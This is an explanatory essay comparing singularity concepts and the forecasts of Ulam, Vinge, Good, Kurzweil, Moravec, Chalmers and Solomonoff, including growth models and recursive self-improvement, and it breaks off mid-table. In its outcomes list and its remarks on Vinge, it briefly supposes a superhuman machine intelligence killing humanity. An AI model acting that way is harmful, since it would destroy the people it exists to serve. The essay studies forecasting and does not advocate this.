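# Whether human extinction will come before a technological singularity, and whether the singularity idea misreads how computers advance

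## What "singularity" and "extinction before it" mean

A technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which machine-driven technological change becomes so fast that human affairs can no longer continue as before, or that people can no longer predict them as before. The idea dates from the 1950s, when it was a remark about the pace of invention, and it later became a forecast about artificial intelligence (AI). Some writers expect a singularity within decades. Sceptics say the forecast misreads how computers improve, and others suspect that humanity will die out before one happens. Whether either doubt is right depends a good deal on what "singularity" and "extinction" mean, and people often use these words in different senses.

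### Three ideas under one name

The oldest of the ideas is accelerating change. In *John von Neumann*, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with his late friend von Neumann, one of the founders of computing, about how technical progress kept speeding up and seemed to approach "some essential singularity in the history of the race". The words are Ulam's summary, and the sentence does not mention intelligent machines.

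The inventor Ray Kurzweil built a theory on the same idea in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). Each stage of technology supplies better tools for making the next, so change speeds up. He estimated that the overall rate of progress was doubling about every ten years. On this view, the singularity is the part of the curve of progress that looks vertical to the people living through it. Kurzweil has predicted dates for it, which he could do only because he assumes the curve is smooth.

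In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician Irving John Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. This intelligence explosion depends on a machine passing a threshold, and earlier progress need not follow any particular curve. Progress could be slow for a century and then speed up enormously once a machine passed that threshold.

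People now call the loop recursive self-improvement, a term that covers more than Good's idea. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) applies it even when humans still do nearly all the work of building the next AI system, and even when the gains soon taper off. An intelligence explosion is one possible result of the loop.

Vernor Vinge, the novelist and mathematician who popularized the word "singularity", used it to mean a limit of prediction. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry quotes his 1983 column in the magazine *Omni*, where he wrote that once people create intelligences greater than their own, history reaches a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". He was worried partly as a writer, because a story set more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between for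 its world to remain intelligible.

Ten years later Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, listed four routes to the singularity: computers that "wake up", large networks that wake up together with their users, very close links between person and machine, and biological improvement of the brain. He did not much mind which came first, because in each case something smarter than people would then be doing the inventing. He thought von Neumann had still been talking about normal progress, and that without superhuman intelligence the world would get only a glut of technical riches that it never properly absorbed.

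Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the theory of AI, set out this three-way division in an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007). He gave each school a modest claim and a strong one. The modest claims support each other: change speeds up, smarter minds would make the future very strange, and smarter minds could make still smarter ones. The strong claims tend to contradict each other:

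- Accelerating change: technology follows smooth curves, so forecasters can say with fair precision when new inventions will arrive.
- Intelligence explosion: each improvement in intelligence sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, so progress leaves the old curve behind.
- Limit of prediction: only a mind at least as smart as the new one could know what it would do, so nobody can predict anything that follows.

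Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Someone who extends it to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, denies both of the other strong claims. Kurzweil openly rejects the limit of prediction because he thinks people can reason abstractly enough to say meaningful things about life after the singularity.

Kurzweil has the stronger argument on that point. Yudkowsky illustrates the strong claim with IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, saying that you would have to play as well as it did to know where it would move. That is true of individual moves, but asking whether humanity survives a singularity is like asking who will win the game, and a spectator can make a reasonable guess about that without being able to predict any of the moves.

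The division also determines what counts as evidence. If transistors stopped shrinking, that would weaken a forecast based on Moore's law much more than Good's argument, because better software could still produce an intelligence explosion. If each new discovery in AI took far more effort than the last, an intelligence explosion would be much less likely. Vinge's limit could still hold in both cases, since it requires only that something smarter than people is eventually created, however slowly.

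### Four patterns of growth

Much of the dispute concerns the shape of a curve, and four shapes matter. In the table each quantity starts at 1.

| Year | Exponential | Super-exponential | Singular | Logistic (ceiling of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.3 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 64 | 4 | 7 |
| 4 | 16 | 1,024 | infinite | 14 |
| 8 | 256 | about 69 billion | no value | 72 |

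Exponential growth adds a constant percentage in each period, so the doubling time stays fixed. Such growth can be slow. In *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a post on Princeton CITP's technology-policy blog, the computer scientist Ed Felten gives the example of a bank account that earns 1% a year and takes about 70 years to double.

In super-exponential growth, the percentage growth rate keeps rising, so the doubling times shrink. The quantity in the table doubles once in the first year, twice in the second and three times in the third. It becomes enormous but is finite in every year.

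Singular growth would reach infinity at a finite date if its equation held. Ord takes his example from a toy model that the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. Suppose AI systems do all the research that makes computers faster, and run on the computers they improve. Each doubling of computer speed then doubles the speed of the researchers, which halves the wait for the next doubling. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year and the third takes six months. The waits add up to 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years, so the model produces infinitely many doublings in four years. In the table, the singular column stays below the exponential one until after year 3, and nearly all of its growth comes in the last few months.

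A single equation covers the exponential and the singular case. Let *A* be the quantity and suppose that it grows at the rate

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA^{p}$$

where *k* and *p* are constants. With *p* = 1 the growth is exponential. With any *p* above 1 it is singular (the table uses *p* = 2 and *k* = ¼). Because economists like this equation, it is easy to suppose that anything faster than exponential must run off to infinity. Ord shows that this is an accident of the formula. If *A* grows at the rate *A* log *A*, it outruns every exponential and still never reaches infinity at a finite date.

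Logistic growth, the S-curve, looks exponential at first, then slows and levels off at a ceiling. Its growth rate is *kA* − *kA*²/*K*, where *K* is the ceiling. The first term gives exponential growth, and the second slows it but is negligible while *A* is small. For the first two years in the table, the logistic and exponential columns are indistinguishable when rounded.

Felten says that virtually nothing real grows faster than exponentially, and he knows of no theoretical reason to expect a literal singularity in machine intelligence. In a comment below the post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano objected that human population once grew by 0.001% a year, later by 0.01%, then by 0.1% and then by 1%, which cut the doubling time from roughly 70,000 years to 70. Christiano granted that growth rates cannot rise forever, and that the world economy has grown only about exponentially since 1950.

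Felten is surely right to reject literal infinity, but hardly anyone defends it. Kurzweil says that growth rates in his singularity "remain finite, albeit extraordinarily large". Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite; those who use equations that reach infinity at a finite date think the equations will stop fitting before then, though they may fit over a huge range first. Pointing out that every real curve levels off somewhere is therefore a weak objection, since almost everyone agrees that it does. They disagree about how far above the present level that will happen.

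### Extinction, catastrophe and collapse

Extinction means the death of all humans. A disaster that killed 99% of eight billion people would still leave 80 million alive. If their descendants rebuilt, the disaster would have been a recoverable collapse.

An existential catastrophe is an event that either causes human extinction or permanently destroys most of humanity's potential. The second kind includes cases where people survive, such as a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Vinge had a similar idea in mind when he named physical extinction as one possible result of a singularity but said it might not be the scariest, and asked readers to think of how people treat animals.

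These distinctions matter for the order of events. A recoverable collapse is not extinction, but it could delay a singularity by decades or centuries. The science-fiction writers Vinge describes used nuclear war for this purpose.

People confuse the singularity with a weaker event, the arrival of transformative AI, which is AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Steam power and factories remade ordinary life over several generations, and people could follow the changes as they happened. AI could change society that much without any runaway progress, so large social changes would not be enough to show that the singularity has begun, as several technology executives announced in 2026.

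### Which outcomes count

With these terms fixed, the possible futures fall into five groups:

1. Humanity dies out from a cause unrelated to AI, such as an asteroid or a natural pandemic, before any singularity.
2. AI causes human extinction without a singularity. A group might, for instance, use fairly ordinary AI tools to design a pathogen that kills everyone.
3. A singularity comes and humanity survives it.
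4. A singularity comes and kills humanity.
5. Neither event happens for a very long time.

Only the first two count as extinction before a singularity. If a runaway machine intelligence killed everyone, the singularity would have come first, even if only by a few days. Someone can therefore believe that AI will very likely kill everyone and still believe that extinction is unlikely to come before the singularity.

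Whether an extinction belongs in the second or fourth group can depend on how the singularity is defined. Suppose a machine smarter than any person improves itself only slowly but still kills everyone. The singularity came first by Vinge's definition, which treats superhuman intelligence as the essential feature, so the deaths belong in the fourth group. It never happened by the definition at the start of this section, because technological change didn't run away, so the deaths belong in the second group. Estimates of which event comes first can therefore differ only because they use different definitions.

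Vinge described how the fifth group might begin. If brains were far more powerful than most researchers believed, or if engineers could not automate the design of ever more complex hardware, computer performance would level off. The world would have some very powerful machines, none of which ever "woke up". He thought people would probably see this as a golden age, and also as the end of progress.

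### Why the two questions belong together

If forecasters have misread the computing trend and a singularity is further off than they expect, extinction is more likely to come first, because there is more time for an asteroid, a plague or some other disaster to cause it. Suppose that the hazard rate of extinction from causes other than AI, meaning the chance that it happens in a given year if it has not happened yet, is a steady 1 in 1,000. (This figure is an illustration, not an estimate.) If a singularity is 30 years off, the chance that extinction comes first is about 3%. At 300 years it is about 26%, and at 3,000 years it is about 95%.

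Delay can also reduce the risk of extinction. If AI turns out to be harder to build than its enthusiasts think, the singularity would come later, but so would some of the ways AI could kill people. People would also have more time to reduce the other dangers, in which case the hazard rate would not stay constant. Good, by contrast, thought delay was dangerous, and his paper opens: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Ulam reports that after the Second World War von Neumann thought another calamity was extremely likely and almost immediate, but it did not come.

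## The argument from trends in computing

The best-known argument for expecting a singularity within decades starts from the price of computing. Computers have been getting faster and cheaper for about a century, at a pace that looks regular on a chart. If the trend continues, anyone who knows roughly how much computing a human brain does can estimate when a cheap machine will do as much. The roboticist Hans Moravec made this argument, as did Kurzweil, who added a theory of why the trend should last.

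### What Moore observed

In 1965 Gordon Moore, an engineer who later became chairman of Intel, estimated that the number of components on an integrated circuit (a chip) was doubling every year. In 1975 he revised the doubling time to two years, the version people now call Moore's law. The revision reduced the projected growth over a decade from a factor of about 1,000 to a factor of 32.

Moore counted the parts on a chip, but smaller transistors are also cheaper, and they switch faster because electrons have less distance to travel. Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, estimated that a dollar bought one transistor in 1968 and about ten million in 2002, and that transistors became roughly a thousand times faster over thirty years. He and Moravec therefore tracked computation per dollar. That measure also applies to machines without transistors, so they could extend the trend back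 to the start of the twentieth century.

### From the retina to a date

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, began with the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Researchers understood it well, and they had already written robot vision programs that did similar work. His calculation goes as follows:

1. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second.
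2. A vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection. Matching the retina therefore takes 1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 1 billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second).
3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes about 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second.
4. The date to look for is the year in which a machine that powerful costs about $1,000.

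The price matters because the biggest supercomputers of 1998 were already within a factor of 100 of the target. But they cost tens of millions of dollars, and Moravec saw no reason to use one to imitate a single person when so many real people were available. He expected humanlike machines to make economic sense only once they cost less than humans.

To chart the price trend, he plotted 150 machines built between 1900 and 1997. The computation that a given sum could buy rose a thousandfold from 1900 to 1940, and a millionfold from 1940 to 1980. Computer capacity doubled every two years after the war, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months in the late 1990s. At the late-1990s pace, suitable machines would arrive in the 2020s.

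Moravec looked for support in chess. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, processed moves at a speed equivalent to 3 million MIPS, about a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, which would explain why the two were so evenly matched. This is weak support, because the match itself is the only evidence for that fraction.

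In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled that in 1974 he had estimated the brain's computing power at about a trillion operations per second. For his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he raised this to 10 trillion and predicted that a $10,000 computer would reach that level by about 2020 or 2030. For his next book, *Robot*, he scaled up from the retina by volume instead of by number of neurons, since brain neurons tend to be much larger than retinal ones. This raised the estimate to 100 trillion, which he now expected from a $1,000 machine by about 2030. The later target requires 100 times as much computation per dollar, but the predicted date hardly changed because new data showed that prices were falling faster than he had thought.

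The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) used much the same method in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* He compared estimates of the brain's processing power with the hardware trend, considered how people might create the software, and made a case for superhuman AI arriving within the first third of the twenty-first century.

### Kurzweil's succession of S-curves

Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns is meant to explain why the trend in computing should continue, since a trend line alone gives no reason to expect that. He argues that each method of building computers, which he calls a paradigm, follows an S-curve and levels off as engineers exhaust it. Money then flows into research on a replacement, which is usually already in use in some small market. In the 1950s, for example, engineers shrank vacuum tubes until they could shrink them no further. By about 1960 transistors had a strong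 market in portable radios, and they then replaced vacuum tubes in computers.

Kurzweil counts five paradigms so far: electromechanical calculators like those used in the 1890 US census, machines built from relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors, and integrated circuits, the only paradigm Moore's law covers. Each paradigm follows an S-curve that starts before the previous one has quite finished and rises higher, so together they trace a continuing exponential.

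Kurzweil has an answer to the common objection that exponential growth always runs out of something, as when rabbits reach a new country and multiply until they run short of food and space. He agrees that every paradigm ends this way, but he expects another to replace it. In his 2001 essay he predicted that Moore's law would end by 2019, with transistor features only a few atoms wide, and that three-dimensional circuits would take over. The end of Moore's law is therefore part of his forecast, which would fail if one paradigm ran out and no successor was ready.

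He accepts that physics limits the whole series, but he estimates that a one-kilogram computer could still perform at least 10⁴² calculations per second without producing much heat. That is 10²⁶ times his estimate for a human brain, or about 86 further doublings.

### Why he expected the doubling time to shrink

Kurzweil plotted the calculations per second that $1,000 would buy on 49 machines from across the twentieth century. On a chart with a logarithmic scale, exponential growth makes a straight line. His points curved upwards. The doubling time was three years between 1910 and 1950, two years between 1950 and 1966, and about one year by 2001. (Critics dispute how he built his charts.)

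His explanation has two parts. Designers use computers to design computers, so knowledge of how to build them grows in proportion to the computing power available. If *V* is computing power per dollar, and *V* is proportional to that knowledge, then *dV*/*dt* = *kV*, which is ordinary exponential growth. Spending on computing also grows exponentially, because better computers attract more money. With spending *N* = *N*₀*e*^(*ct*), the equation becomes

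$$\frac{dV}{dt} = kN_0e^{ct}V, \qquad\text{so}\qquad V = V_0\exp\left[\frac{kN_0}{c}\left(e^{ct}-1\right)\right]$$

This is double exponential growth, a kind of super-exponential growth in which the exponent itself grows exponentially. (The solution printed in Kurzweil's essay is slightly different. Its exponent grows only with the square of time, which is faster than exponential but slower than double exponential.) The curve he fitted to the data is a true double exponential:

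$$\text{calculations per second per \$1,000} = 10^{\,6\times 3.4^{(y-1900)/100}\;-\;11}$$

where *y* is the year. It gives one calculation every 28 hours in 1900 and about 2.5 billion a second in 2000. The doubling time on this curve falls from about four years in 1900 to 1.2 years in 2000, and to eight months by the late 2040s.

Nothing in the formula reaches infinity, and Kurzweil did not think technology would. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he calls "singularity" a metaphor for a change too radical to understand with our present intelligence.

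### Kurzweil's dates

To turn the curve into dates, he needed an estimate of the brain's computing speed. In 2001 he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second.

In 2005 Kurzweil based his estimate instead on attempts to reproduce the functions of parts of the brain. Moravec's work on the retina implied 10¹⁴ calculations per second for the whole brain. Software that located sounds as well as a person does needed about 10¹¹, and the regions responsible hold at least 0.1% of the brain's neurons, which also implied about 10¹⁴. A simulation of 10,000 neurons in the cerebellum implied 10¹⁵. Kurzweil settled on 10¹⁶ to be cautious. It is encouraging that the estimates roughly agree, but all three assume that the rest of the brain needs about as much computing for its size as the small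 part that had been imitated.

| | Kurzweil in 2001 | Kurzweil in 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| One brain, in calculations per second | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 10¹⁶ |
| $1,000 buys one brain's worth | about 2023 | about 2020 |
| $1,000 buys all human brains' worth | about 2049 | by 2050 |

In Kurzweil's 2005 book, the price trend alone gave 2025 as the date when computing power equal to a single human brain would become affordable. He chose an earlier date because special-purpose chips and idle computers connected to the internet could provide more computing for the same money.

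His timetable allowed about another decade after the hardware for the software to be developed. He has predicted since 1999 that a machine will pass a Turing test by 2029, meaning that a judge will be unable to tell its written conversation from a person's.

Kurzweil reached 2045 by a separate calculation, using the world's total spending on computers. In the early 2030s, he estimated, $1,000 would buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second. The world would be spending $1 trillion a year, a billion times as much, so each year's new machines would provide 10²⁶ calculations per second, about equal to all living human brains. He does not call this the singularity, because he does not consider equalling humanity a profound expansion of intelligence. He sets the singularity in the mid-2040s, when $1,000 alone would buy 10²⁶ calculations per second and a year's new machines would have a billion times the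 capacity of all human brains.

The choice of a billion is a judgement about how much change is enough for a singularity, and the trend can't determine it. Someone who thought a thousandfold expansion would transform human life could use the same figures to put the singularity in the second half of the 2030s.

In his 2024 book, Kurzweil kept his predicted dates of 2029 and 2045. He calculated that a dollar then bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as in 2005, adjusted for inflation. This implies a doubling about every 16 months, somewhat slower than the yearly doubling he had reported in 2005.

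### Working the extrapolation once

Anyone can repeat the basic calculation. If the doubling time stays fixed,

$$\text{years to wait} = \text{doubling time} \times \log_2\left(\frac{\text{target}}{\text{starting capacity}}\right)$$

In 2005, by Kurzweil's account, a personal computer did a little over 10⁹ calculations per second. His target of 10¹⁶ is 10 million times as much, which takes 23.3 doublings. At one doubling a year, the machine arrives in 2028. (His own curve gives 2025 because its doublings keep getting quicker.)

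If the brain does 100 times as much computing as he thought, the machine needs about 6.6 more doublings (log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6) and arrives in 2035. If he overestimated by the same factor, it arrives in 2022. The table repeats the calculation for slower trends.

| Doubling time | Brain = 10¹⁴ | Brain = 10¹⁶ | Brain = 10¹⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2022 | 2028 | 2035 |
| 16 months | 2027 | 2036 | 2045 |
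| 24 months | 2038 | 2052 | 2065 |

The argument's greatest strength is that it depends little on the estimate of the brain's computing power. Neuroscientists may disagree about that figure by factors of 100 or 1,000, but as long as the doublings continue, such disagreements shift the predicted date by years rather than centuries. The delays are even shorter if doubling times shrink, as Kurzweil expected. He calculated that the singularity would come only about eight years later if his estimate were too low by a factor of 1,000, and about 21 years later if it were too low by a factor of a billion. He thought simulating every neuron in detail might take 10¹⁹ calculations per second, which is still only 1,000 times his usual figure.

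The doubling time matters more. Increasing it from 12 months to 24 delays the middle estimate by 23 years, much longer than the delay from a hundredfold error about the brain. These estimates hold only while the doublings continue. If growth stopped when machines were still ten times too weak, they would never become powerful enough.

### Will the trend continue?

The argument assumes that computing will keep getting cheaper at roughly its past rate and that enough computing power will produce intelligence.

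Moravec defended the trend by pointing to earlier predictions of its end. In the mid-1970s, when the finest details on chips were approaching 3 micrometres, experienced engineers wrote many articles warning that progress was nearly over. They argued that details that small were close to the wavelength of the light used to make them, that chips would soon run too hot, and that stray radiation was corrupting the smaller memory cells. Engineers solved these problems, and progress sped up. Many of the solutions had existed in research laboratories for years and moved into production once enough money was at stake. Similar warnings appeared in 1996, and Moravec expected them to be wrong too. He listed possible successors to the ordinary transistor, including switches that use the wave behaviour of single electrons and would work better as they shrank.

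Some people in the industry thought Moore's law was a self-fulfilling prophecy because companies published a road map of how advanced chips should be in a given year, then organized their research to get there. Kurzweil replied that computation per dollar was growing exponentially long before anyone made a chip, and that other information technologies behave the same way. For example, the cost of reading a unit of DNA fell from about ten dollars in 1990 to a couple of cents in 2004.

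The long record is evidence against the view that the trend was only a plan made by chip makers. It is weaker evidence that the next paradigm will continue the trend, since five paradigms include only four successful transitions.

### Does computing power bring intelligence?

Moravec thought that AI improves about as fast as its researchers get faster machines. His evidence came mostly from robot vision. At 1 MIPS, a program could follow a white line, at 10 MIPS it could track complicated grey patches, and at 100 MIPS it could follow a road. Programs for reading printed text also improved with faster machines. At 10 MIPS, programmers had to describe the parts of letters by hand, but above 100 MIPS the programs could learn unusual typefaces from examples.

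Moravec thought the history of AI fit his argument too. For decades, the computers available to AI researchers got cheaper but no faster, staying at about 1 MIPS. In the 1970s most of the field did not see this as the main obstacle. Moravec's adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, held that existing computers were powerful enough and that progress depended on theoretical breakthroughs. Available computing power began to grow around 1990 and reached 100 MIPS in expensive workstations by the middle of the decade. Over the same period, robots began to manage tasks such as driving long distances at speed.

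In an exchange with Moravec about the 1998 paper (Moravec and Hanson, 1998), the economist Robin Hanson asked whose computer was supposed to set the pace. If it was the typical researcher's, he said, the field could speed up greatly by giving supercomputers to a few people and firing everyone else. The question is a good one because Moravec's examples show only that certain tasks became possible at certain speeds, not that speed was all the researchers lacked. Moravec himself said in the same exchange that most human intelligence is unconscious and requires a vast store of accumulated knowledge as well as fast hardware.

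Kurzweil calls hardware equal to the brain "a necessary but not sufficient condition" for human-level intelligence. He expected researchers to get the software largely by studying the brain, because scanners were improving exponentially too. He also thought the brain's design had to be fairly simple. The human genome holds about 800 million bytes, or 30 to 100 million after compression, far too little to specify each of the brain's 100 trillion connections. Much of the detail must therefore come from general rules of growth and from learning, and a machine could use similar rules.

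Kurzweil thought that a computer that reached human-level intelligence would soon far exceed it. A computer can copy what it has learned to any number of other machines, while a person who learns French cannot copy that knowledge into someone else's head. Computer circuits also run far faster than neurons. He imagined a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent than today's and thinking a thousand times faster. Their inventions, he thought, would include technology to make themselves even more intelligent.

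## The argument from machines that improve themselves

The dates Moravec and Kurzweil predicted depend on computers getting steadily cheaper for decades. Good argued that one machine better than people at designing machines would be enough to start an intelligence explosion. He also cannot have been extending Moore's law, because his argument came first. In a note reproduced in the blog post *Good 1964*, he says that his paper grew out of talks he gave in October 1962 and January 1963, and that he finished the first draft in April 1963. Moore published his first estimate in 1965.

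### Good's premises

Good's reasoning takes only a few sentences, and it has five steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. (This is a definition.)
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can, including one better than itself.
4. That machine could do the same, and so could each of its successors.
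5. Machine intelligence would therefore rise rapidly and leave human intelligence far behind.

Step 3 holds because people built the original machine, so it is no better than the best machine people can design. Since it is a better designer than people are, it can build a machine better than any they could design, and therefore better than itself.

Ord points out that step 4 is only implicit in the paper. Even with step 4, the conclusion doesn't quite follow, because each machine might improve on the last by a smaller and smaller margin or take longer and longer to build. Good needs a further premise about the size and timing of the gains to get from step 4 to step 5.

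Good's argument also depends on somebody building the first machine. He thought its designers would have to understand more about the human brain, or human thought, or both, and he spent much of the paper on a theory of how groups of brain cells represent meanings and memories. Coefficient Giving's *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* quotes a report from 1959 in which he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", if anyone managed it within a century. That puts it between about 1972 and 1989. The forecast's failure shows that he underestimated how hard the first machine would be to build, but it isn't evidence about what such a machine could do afterwards.

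### Chalmers's reconstruction

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, restated the argument so that opponents could see exactly which step they had to deny. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His premises are:

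1. People will build AI before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will come soon after.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will come soon after.

Chalmers qualifies each premise with "absent defeaters", meaning unless something such as a disaster intervenes. It follows, on the same condition, that AI++ will arrive before too long. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, periods he chose to be cautious. In 2010 he thought human-level AI would probably arrive before 2100, though he would be surprised to see it within three decades.

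He supports premise 1 with two arguments, neither of which depends on the price of chips. The first is that the brain appears to be a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan ahead, should be able to produce it faster.

Premise 2 depends on how people build the first human-level AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if its users can easily improve it to get a more intelligent system. Human reproduction is not extendible, since parents can't have more intelligent children by getting better at reproducing. Simulating a brain may not be either, because a more accurate copy of an ordinary brain is still an ordinary brain. Machine learning probably is extendible, because researchers can improve the learning algorithm or train the system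 for longer. Premise 3 is Good's loop, in which intelligent machines design more intelligent ones.

### Extinction as an exception

Chalmers uses "defeater" to mean anything that prevents intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. He divides them into two kinds. Situational defeaters are unfavourable circumstances, such as an energy shortage or a disaster. He mentions nuclear war, global warfare and a nanotechnology accident. Motivational defeaters are cases where people or machines could go on creating such systems but don't want to, or where somebody stops them.

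Chalmers's argument therefore makes an explicit exception for extinction before a singularity. If a war killed everyone in 2060, all three of his premises could still be true. Chalmers says that nothing within the study of AI can rule such disasters out, so anyone forecasting from his conclusion must get the probability of a disaster from outside that field. His cautious timescale makes that probability matter more.

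He was careful not to define a defeater as anything that prevents a singularity, because the conclusion would then be close to trivial. If AI research became too hard for each new machine to make much progress, that would make premise 3 false rather than count as a defeater. Early extinction would therefore not contradict any of his premises, but one of them could be false if the singularity idea misreads how machines improve.

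Chalmers thought motivational defeaters were the most likely kind. One example is that the US government might try to prevent AI or AI+. He discussed this possibility with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, who agreed that the government would not try, because prevention would make a foreign power more likely to develop them first.

### Do cleverer machines make proportionately better designers?

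Premise 3 depends on the claim that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis. If a machine is 10% more intelligent than its designer, it can build a successor at least 10% more intelligent than itself. After *n* generations intelligence has grown by a factor of at least 1.1ⁿ, which passes 100 at the 49th generation.

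He considers what happens if the gains shrink instead. Suppose the first is 10%, the next 5%, the next 2.5%, and so on. Every machine is still better than the one that designed it, but the total gain is

$$1.1 \times 1.05 \times 1.025 \times 1.0125 \times \cdots \approx 1.21$$

Even in an endless series, no machine would be more than about 21% more intelligent than the starting point. Such a series satisfies step 4 of Good's argument without producing an intelligence explosion.

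Chalmers admits that diminishing returns may be the most serious structural obstacle to a singularity, but he finds the proportionality thesis plausible. Among humans, he says, fairly small differences in design ability lead to enormous differences in what people design. Alan Turing, for example, designed a computer, while an average person designs nothing of importance. Chalmers also sees little reason to think that evolution happened to stop near the upper limit of intelligence. He notes that the thesis has to hold for only one type of system that people can build, and only for as many generations as it takes to reach AI++.

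The Turing example is weaker than it looks. It compares two people facing the same problem, whereas each machine in Good's chain faces a new problem, which is to improve on a design that a cleverer machine has already improved. A large advantage on the old problem doesn't show that the new one will be equally manageable. (In 2012 Chalmers expressed mild disappointment that none of the 27 authors who had commented on his paper in a special journal issue had concentrated on this thesis.)

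Felten tested the idea against computer chess in another post on the CITP blog. Chess players have Elo ratings, and a player rated 100 points above an opponent should win about 64% of the time. The best programs' ratings rose almost linearly for more than 30 years, while computing power and algorithm performance both grew exponentially. If exponential improvements in the inputs produce only linear gains in ability, Good's loop would have trouble accelerating.

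But the straight line depends on the scale. A lead of 100 points makes the odds of winning about 1.8 to 1, and each further 100 points multiplies those odds by 1.8 again. So a program that gains points steadily improves its odds against a fixed opponent exponentially. Chalmers accepts that the same problem affects his own argument, since a proportionality thesis that holds on one scale of intelligence will fail on another, such as a logarithmic one. The computer scientist Toby Walsh makes much the same objection. As Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) summarize it in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, growth can look exponential on one measure and ordinary on another.

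To avoid arguing about scales of intelligence, Chalmers considers a narrower ability that contributes to building AI, such as programming. He calls a system's level of this ability *G*, and the highest level in any system it could create *G*′. The ability explodes if *G*′ is above *G* for people today, and if *G*′ rises at least in proportion to *G* from one generation to the next. Other abilities then rise too, to the extent that they depend on *G*. Chess is a poor test of this version because being good at chess doesn't help a program write a better chess program. A proper test would have to measure how much AI improves when the systems that do AI research improve by a given amount.

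### Solomonoff's model

Chalmers distinguishes an intelligence explosion from a speed explosion, in which machines think faster without becoming cleverer. He quotes a short version of the argument for a speed explosion from an essay that Yudkowsky wrote in 1996 and later marked as obsolete. In it, AIs working as researchers double the speed of their own computers after two years, then after one more year, then after six more months, and so on, so that infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

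This is a simplification of a model from Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, which also takes account of money. Let *c* be the size of the computer science community, counting AI researchers as well as human ones, and let *x* be the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. If the world spends money on AI researchers at a steady rate *R*, then

$$\frac{dc}{dt} = Rx, \qquad \frac{d\ln x}{dt} = Ac$$

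The left-hand equation means that the community grows faster when computing is cheaper. By the other one, a community twice as large makes computing cheaper twice as fast. Solomonoff set *A* at 0.173, so that a community of constant size would halve the cost of computing every four years, the rate he observed in 1985. Together the equations give

$$\frac{dc}{dt} = R + \frac{A}{2}\left(c^2 - 1\right)$$

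The squared term makes this growth singular, so *c* reaches infinity at a finite date for any positive *R*. When *R* = 1, each year's spending could buy, at the starting price, AI researchers equal to the whole human community. Solomonoff calculated that *c* would then reach infinity after about 4.6 years. With a tenth of that spending it would take about 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21.5.

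Solomonoff also suggested dates. He guessed that hardware with the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 million in 1985. He thought 10,000 such machines, costing $100 billion, would match the computer science community. After 40 years of falling prices, they would cost $100 million. If the world then spent $10 million a year, infinity would come about 11 years later, in the mid-2030s. He called infinity "a bit high", but thought the community could easily grow a hundredfold in that time. He compared the effect to giving humanity relativity, aeroplanes, nuclear weapons, space travel and the rest of a century's inventions in one year.

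Nearly all of that growth comes at the end. With *R* = 0.1, the community takes about five years to double. It reaches ten times its original size about 14 months before its size becomes infinite, and 100 times about six weeks before.

### The assumption that produces the infinity

The infinity comes from assuming that every doubling of computing power per dollar takes the same amount of research. Solomonoff recognized that his equations depended critically on cost continuing to fall exponentially. He saw several new technologies coming that could sustain the fall for a while, but beyond those he had only "a faith based on performance of the past". That past performance may be less favourable than he assumed, because if the number of human researchers was growing while costs halved every four years, each halving was already taking more work than the one before.

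Suppose that each doubling needs *g* times as much research as the last, while each doubling still makes the researchers twice as fast. In the simple version, each wait is then *g*/2 times as long as the one before:

| Research needed for each doubling | Successive waits, in years | Total time for endless doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the last | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 … | 4 years |
| 1.5 times the last | 2, 1.5, 1.1, 0.8 … | 8 years |
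| 1.9 times the last | 2, 1.9, 1.8, 1.7 … | 40 years |
| Twice the last | 2, 2, 2, 2 … | infinite |
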